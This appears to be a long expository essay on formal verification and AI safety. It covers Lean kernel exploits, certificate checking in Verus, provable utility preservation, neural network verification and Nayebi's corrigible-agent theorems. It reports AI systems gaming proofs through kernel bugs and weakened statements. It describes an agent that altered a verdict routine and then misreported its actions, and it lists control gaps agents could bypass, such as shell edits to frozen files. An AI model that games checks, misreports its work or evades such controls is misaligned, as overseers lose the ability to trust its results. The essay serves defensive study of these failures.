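Max and Thomas have bet 256 dollars on whether, within a year, somebody will publish an AI-written Lean proof that passes comparator but has a flaw that takes experienced Lean users at least 48 hours to find. The flaw can be a kernel bug or a subtly wrong statement. Max, who has worked on formal methods for about eight years, bets that it will happen, because reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat and developers have strong financial reasons to apply it to Lean. Thomas, who reviews Lean metaprograms, also expects cheating but thinks people will catch it sooner. His best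 evidence is that exploits tend to fail when somebody examines them in a second way. For instance, if someone writes the malformed definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean source, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel.

Thomas admits that his analysis of wrong statements is thin. These can be well formed, so techniques for exposing broken definitions will not find them. His position is stronger on kernel exploits, since everyone who reviewed the Collatz proof, including Claude, found the cheat.

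### Several kernels, and a verified one

De Moura argues that Lean's architecture held up. His postmortem classes the Collatz fault as an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory. The false proof needed a different bug in each of two implementations, so he thinks checking with an independent kernel still works, provided users keep both kernels up to date. But Brossard quotes him as saying of such bugs that "this is going to keep happening" because AI systems are so good at exploiting them.

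The August bugs give his argument mixed support. Nanoda rejected both exploits of the cache bug, and the overflowing counter did not affect it. But it accepted the false proof that exploited the fourth bug in the table. Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so no program may read data out of a proof, and the kernel has to recognize which types are propositions. When the kernel could not simplify a type far enough to tell, it wrongly assumed the type was not a proposition and allowed programs to read the data.

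Within a month, two false proofs had each passed both kernels. Both exploited errors in reading a field from a record. Programmers who implement the same complicated rules can make mistakes in the same places, so two kernels add less safety than two independent tests would. Adding more kernels still helps. The page *Test "rec-missing-ih"* in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison run by the Lean project, reports how 18 checkers handled a proof of False based on the cache bug. Twelve rejected it and four accepted it, including an old version of the official kernel and one entry called "parse-only". The other two gave neither answer.

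The same test shows why rerunning the same kernel is not an independent check. When an affected kernel replayed the exported proof, it generated the same broken recursor and accepted the result, while kernels that built the recursor differently rejected it.

A stronger remedy is to prove the kernel correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a kernel for Lean, written in Lean, along with a proof that parts of it are correct. Work on this proof had already exposed one soundness bug, which the developers fixed. But Lean4Lean was vulnerable to the Collatz exploit, because its developers had ported its treatment of inductive types from the official kernel and had not yet verified that part. Nested inductive types were among the last parts missing from the proof.

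Even a finished proof about the kernel would need a precise definition of Lean's logic to compare the kernel with. Thomas notes that the current definition is in part "whatever the kernel accepts". A kernel would also have to check that proof, though it could be a different kernel for a simpler logic. Joachim Breitner's lean-inductive-models is a step in this direction. It translates Lean's inductive types into simpler forms that a verified kernel for a simpler logic could check, and it caught both exploits of the cache bug.

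### Auditing axioms

Printing the axioms behind a theorem catches one kind of false proof. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a mismatch that Trail of Bits, a security company, found in a Lean function that extracts part of a string. For one byte at an astronomically large position, the function's definition in Lean's logic gave the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Lean's `native_decide` tactic lets a proof use the result of running compiled code. By evaluating the same call both ways, Trail of Bits proved that the empty string equals a non-empty one. Fermat's Last Theorem followed from this contradiction in a few lines, and Lean's editor marked it as checked.

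The kernel had worked correctly, and the list of axioms revealed the trick. Besides Lean's three standard axioms, the list contained a fourth that `native_decide` had added to record the reliance on compiled code.

The Collatz bug left no such trace. Brossard used it to prove that 0 = 1 with Lean's strictest checking turned on, and Lean reported that the theorem depended on no axioms. An axiom audit lists only the assumptions a proof declares, so it does not reveal a kernel bug. It also does not detect the 1,091 empty statements, because proving True requires no axioms.

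### Freezing the specification

Philipp's paper, from November 2026, puts the most effort into protecting the statements. It concerns Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Verus passes a program's verification conditions to a solver called z3 and accepts the program if z3 reports that no counterexample exists. A solver that finds a counterexample can show it to the user, but when it reports that there is none, the user has nothing to inspect, and solvers have had many soundness bugs.

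Philipp therefore had AI agents extend z3 so that it writes a certificate for each such answer, and build programs that check the certificates. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody read the generated code or proofs. Once a specification has been reviewed, the system rejects changes to it from the agents working on the implementation. Most certificates go to two checkers, one generated from an Isabelle proof and the other written in Rust and verified with Verus. A manifest lists everything that users still have to trust. All 3,726 solver answers that Verus needed for 20 programs passed. Those programs were the three checkers and Philipp's own examples, so the result is weak evidence about arbitrary Verus code.

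One of the bugs that this work exposed shows why a certificate has to refer to the right problem. A solver named Sundance ignored commands that withdraw an assumption. Given a file with two assumptions that would conflict if one had not been withdrawn, it reported a contradiction and supplied a proof. Philipp's verified checker correctly accepted the proof, which was valid, but for a different problem from the one in the file.

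Another bug was in drat-trim, an established proof checker. It read the number −010 as octal, or −8, so it could report a contradiction between a condition that variable 8 is true and another that variable 10 is false. The verified checkers read −010 as −10 and rejected the proof.

Freezing a specification prevents agents from weakening it, but can't correct errors already in it. The definition of how Verus's intermediate language behaves failed four of six independent reviews, while the agents' own validation program reported complete success throughout. In the fourth review, the reviewer produced a false result that passed every automatic check because two programs read the same unusual symbol differently.

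Philipp then attacked the system on purpose. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate. The rules meant to control the agents had six gaps, and three of them show how ordinary the weaknesses were:

- The system blocked changes to frozen files through editing tools, but an agent could change the same file with a shell command.
- The search for forbidden assumptions missed an `assume(false)` in a file that the main program included.
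- A changed output routine could print "verified" for a proof that the checker had rejected.

Philipp closed the gaps, and the same attacks then failed. But the controls still run under the agents' user account, so an agent could bypass them with, for example, a Python script. In an earlier trial, one attacking agent changed the function that prints the verdict and then reported that it had created nothing. Almost all the agents also used the same model, so a reviewing agent may share the blind spots of the agent it reviews.

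One remaining weakness is that the frozen specification for one of the checkers requires only that the result is true whenever the checker accepts a proof. A checker that secretly rejected valid proofs on some trigger, or copied its input to an outsider, would meet this specification. No tool could have caught this, because somebody has to notice that a requirement is missing. Philipp did not build such a checker, but he suggests that a reviewer could fix the specification by also requiring the checker to accept every valid proof, or by demanding an argument about hidden output channels.

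## Proving that a program keeps its utility function

To prove that an agent is safe, someone must first choose the statement to prove. For the array sum, the statement describes the output. An agent is a program that chooses actions, and whether those actions turn out well depends on the weather, other people and many things nobody has modelled. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed a narrower theorem in the essay *Knowability of FAI*. (FAI stands for Friendly AI, his name for AI that is good for humanity.) It would state that if the transistors behave as they should, the program always tries to be Friendly. "Tries to be Friendly" would need an exact definition, covering how the program learns a model of the world, how it identifies the things in that model that matter, and how it chooses between actions.

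All of this happens inside the chip, so the methods of the earlier sections apply. The theorem would show that the program selects its actions by the stated criterion, using the information it has, but not that the program succeeds. It also would not apply to a chip in which cosmic rays had flipped the wrong transistors.

Yudkowsky (2005), in *Technical definitions of FAI*, made the idea more formal by proposing that a technical definition of Friendliness would be an invariant that one can prove a self-improving program obeys. The simplest candidate is that the program keeps its utility function, but "keeps" can mean several things.

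### Four claims in one phrase

Suppose an agent acts in rounds. In round t it has a stored utility function U_t and beliefs b_t, and takes an action a_t. Its programmers chose the initial utility function, U₀.

- *Preservation:* U_t = U₀ in every round.
- *Choice:* no available action has a higher expected utility than a_t, according to U_t and b_t.
- *Belief:* b_t is what a stated rule gives for the agent's observations so far.
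- *Meaning:* U₀ ranks outcomes the way its authors intended.

Preservation and choice together imply that a_t is the best action according to the original utility function, because preservation lets us replace U_t with U₀ in the choice theorem. The example of a small agent shows how some of the four can hold without the others. Every morning the agent reads a moisture sensor and decides whether to water a plant.

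```
addresses 0–3:    U[water,dry] = 8    U[water,wet] = 2
                  U[wait,dry]  = 0    U[wait,wet]  = 10
addresses 4–103:  log of the last 100 readings

k := 0
every morning:
1   r := sensor reading   (1 = dry, 0 = wet)
2   if r = 1 then b := 80 else b := 20
3   W := b·U[water,dry] + (100 − b)·U[water,wet]
4   N := b·U[wait,dry]  + (100 − b)·U[wait,wet]
5   if W > N then a := water else a := wait
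6   memory[4 + k] := r
7   k := k + 1; if k = 100 then k := 0
8   carry out a
```

Here b is the probability, in percent, that the soil is dry. After a dry reading, W = 80·8 + 20·2 = 680 and N = 80·0 + 20·10 = 200, so the agent waters. After a wet reading, W = 320 and N = 800, so it waits.

### The proof for the table

We want to prove that the table at addresses 0–3 never changes. Only line 6 writes to memory, and it writes outside the table as long as k is not negative. But the claim that the table is unchanged does not restrict k, so induction on this claim alone fails, as it did for the compiler for sums. We need the stronger invariant that the table has its original contents *and* 0 ≤ k ≤ 99.

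The invariant holds at the start. If it holds one morning, line 6 writes to an address between 4 and 103, which is outside the table, and line 7 changes k to k + 1, or to 0 if k + 1 is 100. So it holds the next morning too, and by induction every morning.

Suppose instead that the programmer had filled the log from the other end, starting with k = 99 and subtracting 1 each time, and had forgotten the reset. The program works for the first 100 mornings, so a test of that length would not reveal the error. On morning 101, k is −1, and line 6 writes the reading, 0 or 1, to address 3, replacing the 10 points for leaving wet soil alone. The next morning, N is at most 80 and W at least 320, so the agent waters whatever the sensor reads. By the end of morning 104, the log has overwritten the other three entries too. The induction fails at the step from k = 0 to k = −1.

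The broken agent still satisfies the choice theorem, since it takes the best action according to the table it now has. Three other faults leave the table alone:

| Fault | Still true | False | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| line 5 tests W < N | preservation | choice | waters wet soil, leaves dry soil dry |
| line 2 has 80 and 20 the wrong way round | preservation, choice | belief | waters wet soil, leaves dry soil dry |
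| the authors typed 20 instead of 2 for watering wet soil | preservation, choice, belief | meaning | waters every morning |

The faults in lines 5 and 2 produce the same behaviour, so watching the agent would not reveal whether it chooses badly or believes the wrong things. Reading the program would, because the beliefs and the table are in separate parts of it.

### What the other theorems would need

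Proving the choice theorem requires a case split on line 5 and a proof that the arithmetic does not wrap around. With 32-bit signed numbers, it does not wrap around if the entries are between 0 and about 21 million. The proof is easy because there are only two actions to compare. With more complicated actions, finding the best one can be the hardest part of the problem.

To cover the program's beliefs, the specification must include a model of the sensor. Suppose the soil is dry on half of all mornings and the reading is right 80% of the time. After a dry reading, the probability of dry soil is then 0.5·0.8 / (0.5·0.8 + 0.5·0.2) = 0.8, which matches line 2. The theorem is about this model, so if the real sensor sticks at "dry", the program will overwater the plant even though the theorem is still true.

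Proving that the table expresses what its authors want is different, because the proof would need a second formal statement of their wishes to compare with the table. That statement can be partial. It might say that watering dry soil should score higher than leaving it dry, and that leaving wet soil alone should score higher than watering it. Those two inequalities would have caught the mistyped 20. But the table also implies that the agent waters whenever it assigns dry soil a probability above 50%. An owner who knows that drought kills the plant, while too much water only slows its growth, would want a lower threshold, and neither inequality would reveal the mismatch.

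In a more alarming example from Yudkowsky, a program provably always maximizes its "reward channel", which its designers think of as a big green button attached to the machine. The program might alter the channel so that the formal definition applies to an internal counter, which is easier to increase. The counter would satisfy the definition and the theorem would still hold, "but you would have proved something unhelpful".

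He divided the task into four problems: specify a class of invariants that one can prove about self-improving programs, build a program that proves it follows one of them, find a formal procedure for turning a human intention into an invariant, and "intend something good". The plant agent never rewrites itself, so it avoids most of the difficulty in the first two. For the intention, he wanted the AI to check the entire process that produced it, including its programmers' mistakes, but he had not worked out how. He thought the AI might do this with 90% confidence instead of the near certainty possible for circuits.

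He also wanted designers to include hardware errors in the model and to require that one flipped bit not destroy the system. The plant agent could store three copies of its table and read each entry by majority vote. Preservation would then hold despite any single flipped bit in the table, though `b` and `k` would still be unprotected.

### Agents without a table

The proofs above refer to the table by its address, but a trained neural network has no such address. Its behaviour comes from many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusted until the outputs were good enough, and nobody wrote a goal into any particular part of them.

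We could still prove that the weights don't change. If the program that runs the network never writes to the memory that holds them, this follows by the same induction as before. But the proof guarantees only that the network keeps computing the same function, whatever that function is.

The choice theorem is a bigger problem because it has to refer to a specific utility function. Proving that the network maximizes *some* utility function is no use, because every deterministic program does. Any such program is optimal under a function that gives 1 point to whatever it does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Even the plant agent with the faulty line 5 is optimal in this sense. Somebody has to name the function first and then show that the network's choices agree with it in every situation the theorem covers.

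*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that if we could state exactly what a correct answer is, we probably wouldn't need a neural network, but that we can still state many other desirable properties.

Researchers therefore prove narrower facts about inputs and outputs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives the standard form. For a network f, a set X of inputs and a property ψ, researchers prove that ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X. The most common property is local robustness, which means that an image classifier gives the same label to every image within a small distance of a given one.

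Verifiers compute limits on the outputs, layer by layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate the difficulty with an example that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between −1 and 1. The next layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the output is y₁ + y₂. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 3. Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2, so if we treat them as unrelated, we get a limit of 4 and the proof fails. If we keep them as formulas in the inputs, the output is 2x₁, which never exceeds 2.

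Real networks also contain steps such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. If a ReLU's input could be positive or negative, no single linear formula describes its output. The verifier can bound the output between straight lines, which is fast but may be too loose to prove the property, or it can treat the two cases separately. Each split can double the number of cases. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method that always gives an answer can take exponential time.

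### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on thirteen tools that tried to prove such properties. The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The problems included these:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
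|---|---|---|
| safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | two conditions, for every state in a bounded space of 2 to 6 variables |
| sentence filters for chatbots | 4,000 | every point in a box of sentence encodings gets the same class |
| aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | ten properties of the turn advice, given five inputs |
| small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | the label is right if every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
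| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | the label is right under small changes to an image |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | the label is right under changes to between one and all 150,528 input values |

The properties proved for the larger networks cover images close to a single given image, while those that cover a whole space of situations have been proved for networks with a few thousand parameters and a handful of inputs.

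Even local robustness takes a lot of computation to prove. One classifier in the report labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly, and the leading tool could certify 66.0% of the images against changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks were still undecided after 1,000 seconds. Memory is also a constraint. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 outputs needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. By dividing the weights of wide networks between two graphics processors, they cut peak memory by 34–39% without changing the computed limits.

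The safety certificates are the most similar to the plant proof. A certificate is a network that marks some states of a system, such as the positions and speeds of a vehicle, as safe. The verifier has to show that every marked state satisfies the safety constraints, and that the controller's next step from any marked state leads to another marked state. By induction, a system that starts in a marked state never breaks the constraints. The proof involves no utility function and does not depend on how the controller arrived at its decisions. But the verifier needs a complete mathematical model of how the system moves, and the systems in the competition have at most six variables.

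These verdicts also have weaker support than the proofs in earlier sections, because the tools only report "proved" and no kernel checks the reasoning. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result, or possibly a missing counterexample, for the winner and 94 for the tool that came fourth. They list proofs that another program could check as a longer-term goal. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers. The same mismatch occurs when an application proof and a compiler proof define addition differently. The organizers tested claimed counterexamples on one fixed version of one program, and they acknowledge that cases very close to the boundary may depend on that choice.

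### Nayebi's corrigible agent

Another approach keeps an explicit utility function but requires it only to make the agent accept correction, a property called corrigibility, rather than to capture everything people care about. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a five-part definition by Soares and colleagues, under which the agent shuts down when asked, doesn't prevent people from shutting it down, doesn't try to cause its own shutdown, makes sure that any agents it creates also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursues its task.

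The setting is the off-switch game, which models any situation in which an agent can leave a decision to a person, according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017). In Nayebi's version, the agent can act at once and disable the switch, propose an action and wait for a person to approve it or switch the agent off, or switch itself off. Neither the agent nor the person sees the whole situation.

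Nayebi first considers agents that maximize one stream of reward, and shows that no single reward function makes them corrigible in all worlds of a certain kind. In these worlds, shutdown gives zero reward forever, some disasters give positive reward, and the agent can tamper with its reward so that every later reward is more than twice the highest real one.

His remedy is a sum of five terms with strictly decreasing weights. The example weights below satisfy his conditions when the task's value lies between −1 and 1 and any side effect carries a penalty of a full point.

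| Term | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | 7 |
| switch access | minus the agent's effect on the chance that the off switch works | 6 |
| truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 | 4 |
| caution | minus the agent's average effect on a list of other quantities | 3 |
| task | usefulness, from −1 to 1 | 1 |

An agent that waits, tells the truth and has no side effects scores at least 7 + 4 − 1 = 10. Acting without approval scores at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, and waiting but lying at most 7 − 4 + 1 = 4. So no amount of usefulness on the task can make up for skipping approval or lying. Nayebi's first theorem generalizes this to all weights with large enough gaps, but the gaps may have to be very large. If a side effect could carry a penalty as small as 0.01, caution would need more than 200 times the weight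 of the task.

Nayebi's theorem is about every *optimal* agent, so it presupposes the choice theorem. It could be combined with the plant proofs, which show that a program maximizes U₀, because it shows that whatever maximizes this particular U₀ waits for approval. Much of the result follows directly from the definition of U₀, which gives the most points for waiting. The hard part is computing the function's terms. For example, Nayebi defines truth for messages in a finite formal language, where each message comes with the set of situations in which it is true, but English sentences have no such set.

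An agent that waits for approval can still cause harm. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are independent, since a person can approve harmful actions. To get both, he assumes that the person switches the agent off whenever its proposed action looks worse than shutdown, and that shutting down immediately does no harm on average.

### Errors and longer runs

A real agent would only approximate the five terms and would not always find the best action. For a single round, Nayebi bounds the probability of a failure (acting without approval, lying or having a side effect) by a constant times the total error, which is four times the error in the utility function plus the error in choosing the best action. With the weights above, the constant is 7/3. If both errors are 0.01, the total is 0.05 and the bound is about 12%.

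The paper's summary describes the error in the learned terms as a mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem uses the largest error over all possible histories. A learned measure of truthfulness could be very accurate on average and still badly wrong in one rare situation, and the theorem would then guarantee very little. Establishing a worst-case limit for a neural network would require a proof of the kind the verifiers above attempt, but over every history instead of a small box around one input.

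The theorem for many rounds covers only agents that care less than a tenth as much about the next round as about the present one. It discounts the future, so that each round counts γ times as much as the one before, and it requires the safety margin for caution to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is roughly the sum of the weights. That margin is always smaller than the weight of caution, and the conditions on the gaps make M more than 4.5 times that weight. So 9γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, which means γ must be less than 1/10. Larger weights do not help, because both sides of the condition grow together. The bound on failure also contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term per round. For ten rounds with γ below 1/10, this factor exceeds a billion, so the error would have to be extremely small for the bound to be useful.

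Nayebi defines the action of creating another agent so that the new agent inherits the five terms. This assumes the inheritance that a theorem about successors would have to prove. In the version he published in February 2026, the quantities that caution protects also include whether the agent's values have changed, which gives the agent a reason not to rewrite them. That is weaker than the proof for the plant agent, which shows that no write can reach the table. A penalty would not prevent a stray write like the one on morning 101, because the agent does not choose it.

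### No general test for safe agents

Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any program P, one can build an agent that does nothing but run P, then does something forbidden if P stops. This agent violates corrigibility if and only if P stops, so a program that could detect violations in every case would solve the halting problem.

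Proofs about particular agents are possible despite this result. The plant agent has one, and in proof-carrying code the producer supplies the proof, since no general method can always find one. The result does rule out a filter that takes any agent, including one whose values an attacker has rewritten, and always classifies it correctly.

Nayebi gets round this by checking only a fixed number of steps, H. He claims that a randomized algorithm can then efficiently decide whether the probability of misbehaviour within H steps is exactly zero, without revealing the agent's weights or its users' data. The efficiency claim is doubtful as stated. An agent could guess random true-or-false values for the variables of a logical formula and misbehave if they make the formula true. Its probability of misbehaving would be zero exactly when the formula has no solution, and most computer scientists believe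 that no efficient randomized algorithm can decide this for all formulas. Repeated trial runs can show that misbehaviour within H steps is rare, which is useful, but the evidence is statistical, as it is in testing.

### From the theorems to running code

Nayebi's 2025 version called the framework the first "implementable" one and suggested how to measure each term in a language model. Deference would be measured by the probability the model assigns to stopping, truthfulness by factual accuracy on test questions, and caution by distances between the model's internal states. The task term would be an ordinary learned reward. The 2026 version calls the framework the first complete *formal* solution and says that it is not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs".

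To apply the theorem to a running program, somebody would first have to state the game and the theorem in a proof assistant and check Nayebi's written proofs there. They would then need a program that computes the five terms, with a proved limit on its error, and a program that chooses actions, with a proved limit on how far its choices fall short of the best action. Both the weights and the code that computes the terms would have to be preserved. A verified compiler and processor could then extend the result to the circuit, as they do for the word-counting program.

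For an agent as small as the plant waterer, most of these steps look feasible. Its only message might be "the sensor reads dry", which is true or false of a single stored bit, and the approval could come from a button. If a neural network judges whether messages are true, nobody knows how to prove how large its error can be when the network is the size of a language model.

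## When the best action cannot be computed

The choice theorem was easy to prove for the plant agent because the agent compares two whole numbers, and a processor can always determine which is larger. Decision theory usually treats utilities as real numbers, which a program can often only approximate. A real number is computable if some program can calculate it to any desired accuracy, but no program can always determine which of two computable numbers is larger.

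### Two actions that no program can compare

Suppose an agent has to go left or right. Going left has utility 1/2, and going right has utility 1/2 + d. To define d, take any program u and run it on its own text:

- If u prints "right" and stops after k steps, d = 2^−k.
- If u prints "left" and stops after k steps, d = −2^−k.
- Otherwise, d = 0.

So if u prints "left" or "right", that is the better action, and if it never prints either word, the actions are equally good. The number d is computable, because we can find it to within 2^−n by running u for n steps. If u has stopped by then, we know d exactly, and if not, 0 is close enough. If u prints "right" after 40 steps, going right is better by about 10^−12.

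The agent could compute both utilities more and more accurately until the estimates show which is larger. This works if the utilities differ but runs forever if they are equal. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that checking whether two such values are equal is generally harder than finding the larger one when they differ.

The agent may not need to detect a tie, since either action is right when there is one. It only needs a program C that takes u and names an action at least as good as the other, but no such program can exist either. If it did, we could write a program c that reads a text u, runs C on the left-right problem for u, and prints the opposite answer. Given its own text, c prints the opposite of C's answer to the problem for c. The printed word names the better action in that problem, so C chose the worse one.

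For any particular u, one of the two words is a correct answer, and a one-line program can print it. But no single program answers correctly for every u, so an agent that might face any of these problems cannot satisfy the choice theorem.

### Specker's function

When an agent has infinitely many possible actions, even a single decision may have no computable best action. Suppose the plant agent can give any amount of water x from 0 to 1 litre, with utility f(x). Classical mathematics proves that every continuous function on this interval reaches its maximum somewhere. According to *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach* (2016), the logician Andrzej Grzegorczyk asked whether a computable function always reaches its maximum at a computable point. Daniel Lacombe in 1957 and Ernst Specker in 1959 showed that some computable functions do not.

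The maximum value is always computable, because a computable function on this interval comes with a limit on how fast it changes. For example, if moving x by up to 0.001 changes f(x) by less than 0.01, the highest value among 1,001 evenly spaced points is within 0.01 of the maximum.

The location is harder. Specker's construction used an infinite tree of choices, but we can get the same result by packing all the left-right problems into one function. List all programs as u₁, u₂ and so on, and let the nth decimal digit of x answer the nth problem, with 1 for left and 8 for right. The number 0.1881… then answers left, right, right, left. Let

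f(x) = 1 − (the sum of 2^−n · |dₙ| over all problems n that x answers wrongly),

where dₙ is the difference d for the program uₙ. Between numbers written only with 1s and 8s, f follows straight lines, and it is flat below 0.111… and above 0.888….

The maximum of f is 1, because some sequence of answers contains no mistakes. But a program that computed a point with f(x) = 1 would answer every left-right problem correctly, which is impossible. The straight lines also stay below 1. Their endpoints have digits that eventually repeat, so a program can compute them, and each endpoint therefore contains a mistake and has a value below 1.

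No program meets the specification "choose the x with the highest utility" for this f. In Lean, one could still define the best x using the axiom of choice and prove that it is best, but the definition must be marked `noncomputable`.

Ties cause the difficulty here as well. When a problem is a tie, both digits are correct, so f reaches its maximum at many points clustered together. *Cheap Non-standard Analysis and Computability* (2018) proves that a maximum point of a computable function is computable if it is isolated from the others. Specker's problem therefore does not arise for an agent with only one best action in an interval, because that action is computable.

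### Games and ideal agents

Game theory relies on similar existence theorems. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that every continuous map from a square to itself has a fixed point, which is a point the map does not move. *Weihrauch Complexity in Computable Analysis* (2017) cites Orevkov's and Baigger's examples of computable maps with no computable fixed point.

Brouwer's theorem is a common way to prove that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies, possibly involving chance, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Finding an equilibrium is significantly easier than finding a Brouwer fixed point, according to *Weihrauch Complexity in Computable Analysis*, but no program can do it for all games with computable payoffs. The left-right problem is a game with one player, and its equilibria are the best ways to play. If a program could compute an equilibrium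 probability of going right to within 0.1, we could always choose a best action by going right exactly when the estimate exceeded 1/2.

In long games, each player also has to predict opponents who are predicting that player. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs strategies that handle this circularity and are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that approach the right answer, but nobody can tell from the estimates when they are close. Even if the players don't know which game they are in, the strategies converge to an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies.

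The same obstacles affect AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent. AIXI gives some initial weight to every environment in a very large class that includes all computable ones, with more weight on simpler environments. It updates these weights as it observes the world and takes the action with the highest expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that, by definition, no agent has a higher expected reward under those initial weights, but AIXI is not computable.

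Leike and Hutter's proof resembles the argument about c. Suppose that a program computed AIXI's actions. Then there would be a computable environment that runs this program and gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the program would do. Once the agent does anything else, the environment gives a reward of 1 in every later round. AIXI assigns this environment some initial weight w greater than 0. In it, AIXI would always receive 0, and its expected reward would eventually fall below w. But the environment fits everything AIXI has observed, so its weight would still be at least w, and departing from the program would have an expected reward of at least w. AIXI would therefore depart from the program, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

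### Treating all generations equally

Philosophers and economists have wanted some rankings that nobody can even define explicitly, let alone compute. An infinite stream of numbers can represent the utilities of successive generations. Utilitarians such as Henry Sidgwick held that when a person lives should not affect how much their happiness counts. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, considers rankings that compare every two streams consistently, are unaffected by reordering any finite number of generations, and place one stream above another if every generation is better off in it.

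Simple rules fail to rank some streams. One rule prefers a stream if its running total eventually stays ahead by at least some fixed amount. Consider three streams:

```
x = 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …
y = 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …
z = 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …
```

The lead of x over y goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the lead of y over z goes 0, 1, 0, 1, so the rule ranks neither stream above the other in either pair. If we call both pairs ties, x and z must also tie. But x is always ahead of z by 1, so the rule ranks x higher. A complete ranking that agrees with the rule has to break at least one of these ties, and it must do so consistently across infinitely many other streams.

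Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, describes a ranking that does this using a free ultrafilter, which classifies every set of whole numbers as large or small. Exactly one of any set and its complement is large. No finite set is large, the overlap of two large sets is large, and any set that contains a large set is large. One stream is at least as good as another if its running total is at least as high on a large set of dates. If the even dates form a large set, x ties with y and y beats z. If the odd dates do, x beats y and y ties with z.

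The axiom of choice implies that free ultrafilters exist but does not provide a particular one. Zame proves that no other approach avoids this problem, by showing that a fair ranking cannot be measurable. If it were, there would be a definite probability that one stream beats another when each generation's utility is chosen at random between 0 and 1. Reordering finitely many generations doesn't affect which stream is better, so by a law of probability this chance is either 0 or 1. Both streams have the same chance of winning, so it must be 0, and almost all pairs would be ties.

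Some stream t therefore ties with almost every stream. Cap each generation's utility slightly below 1, with the caps so close to 1 that more than half of all streams stay within them. Then raise every generation's utility in these streams by a small amount, without exceeding 1. The raised streams also make up more than half of all streams, so for some of them both the original and the raised version tie with t. The two versions must then tie with each other, but the raised one is better for every generation, a contradiction.

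Dependent choice, which suffices for most of classical analysis, is consistent with every set of real numbers being measurable, so it is not enough to prove that a fair ranking exists. Zame also shows that even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can write a formula for a ranking and prove that it is fair. Lauwers reaches a similar conclusion for streams containing only 0s and 1s, if a ranking must also prefer a stream that is better for infinitely many generations and worse for none. Greinecker and Nielsen, in their correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, give a counterexample to one of Zame's preliminary theorems but confirm that the results described here stand.

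A proof about an agent could begin "let R be a fair ranking", but the agent could never look up which outcomes R ranks higher. The agent can instead compute a discounted total. If each generation counts 99% as much as the one before, for example, the 101st counts about 37% as much as the first. If the designers fix a last generation, the agent can add up utilities without discounting, but any later generations count for nothing.

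### Settling for a margin

For the left-right problem and Specker's function, the agent can aim for an action within a stated margin ε of the best. The method, which Leike and Hutter use for a finite number of actions, is to estimate each action's utility to within ε/2 and take the action with the highest estimate. If a is the chosen action and b is the best one, then

U(a) > estimate(a) − ε/2 ≥ estimate(b) − ε/2 > U(b) − ε.

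For the left-right problem with ε = 0.001, running u for 11 steps is enough, because any difference that has not yet appeared is smaller than 2^−11, or about 0.0005. The choice theorem then becomes "no available action has an expected utility more than ε higher than a_t's", which a program can satisfy.

The harm the margin can do depends on which actions fall within it. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000 points lowers the expected score by 0.001, so an agent with a margin of 0.002 might take that risk for no benefit. Losses can also add up over many rounds. The margin does less harm if the utility function leaves wide gaps between acceptable and unacceptable actions. With the example weights for Nayebi's corrigible agent, waiting truthfully and without side effects scores at least 6 points more in a single round than lying or acting without approval, so if that option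 is available, an agent within 5 points of the best score still waits and tells the truth.

A margin helps only if the agent can compute expected utilities to a known accuracy. It can do this if it knows the environment, which must be computable and never end, and if the discount on future rewards is computable. But Leike and Hutter construct a version of AIXI for which no algorithm can always choose an action within 1/9 of the best. This version puts most of its prior weight on an environment where one action earns 1/2 in every later round. The other action earns 1 in every later round if a given program halts, and otherwise the environment ends. The expected values of the two actions differ by at least 1/8, so an algorithm that always chose within 1/9 of the best would solve the halting problem.

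### Finite problems

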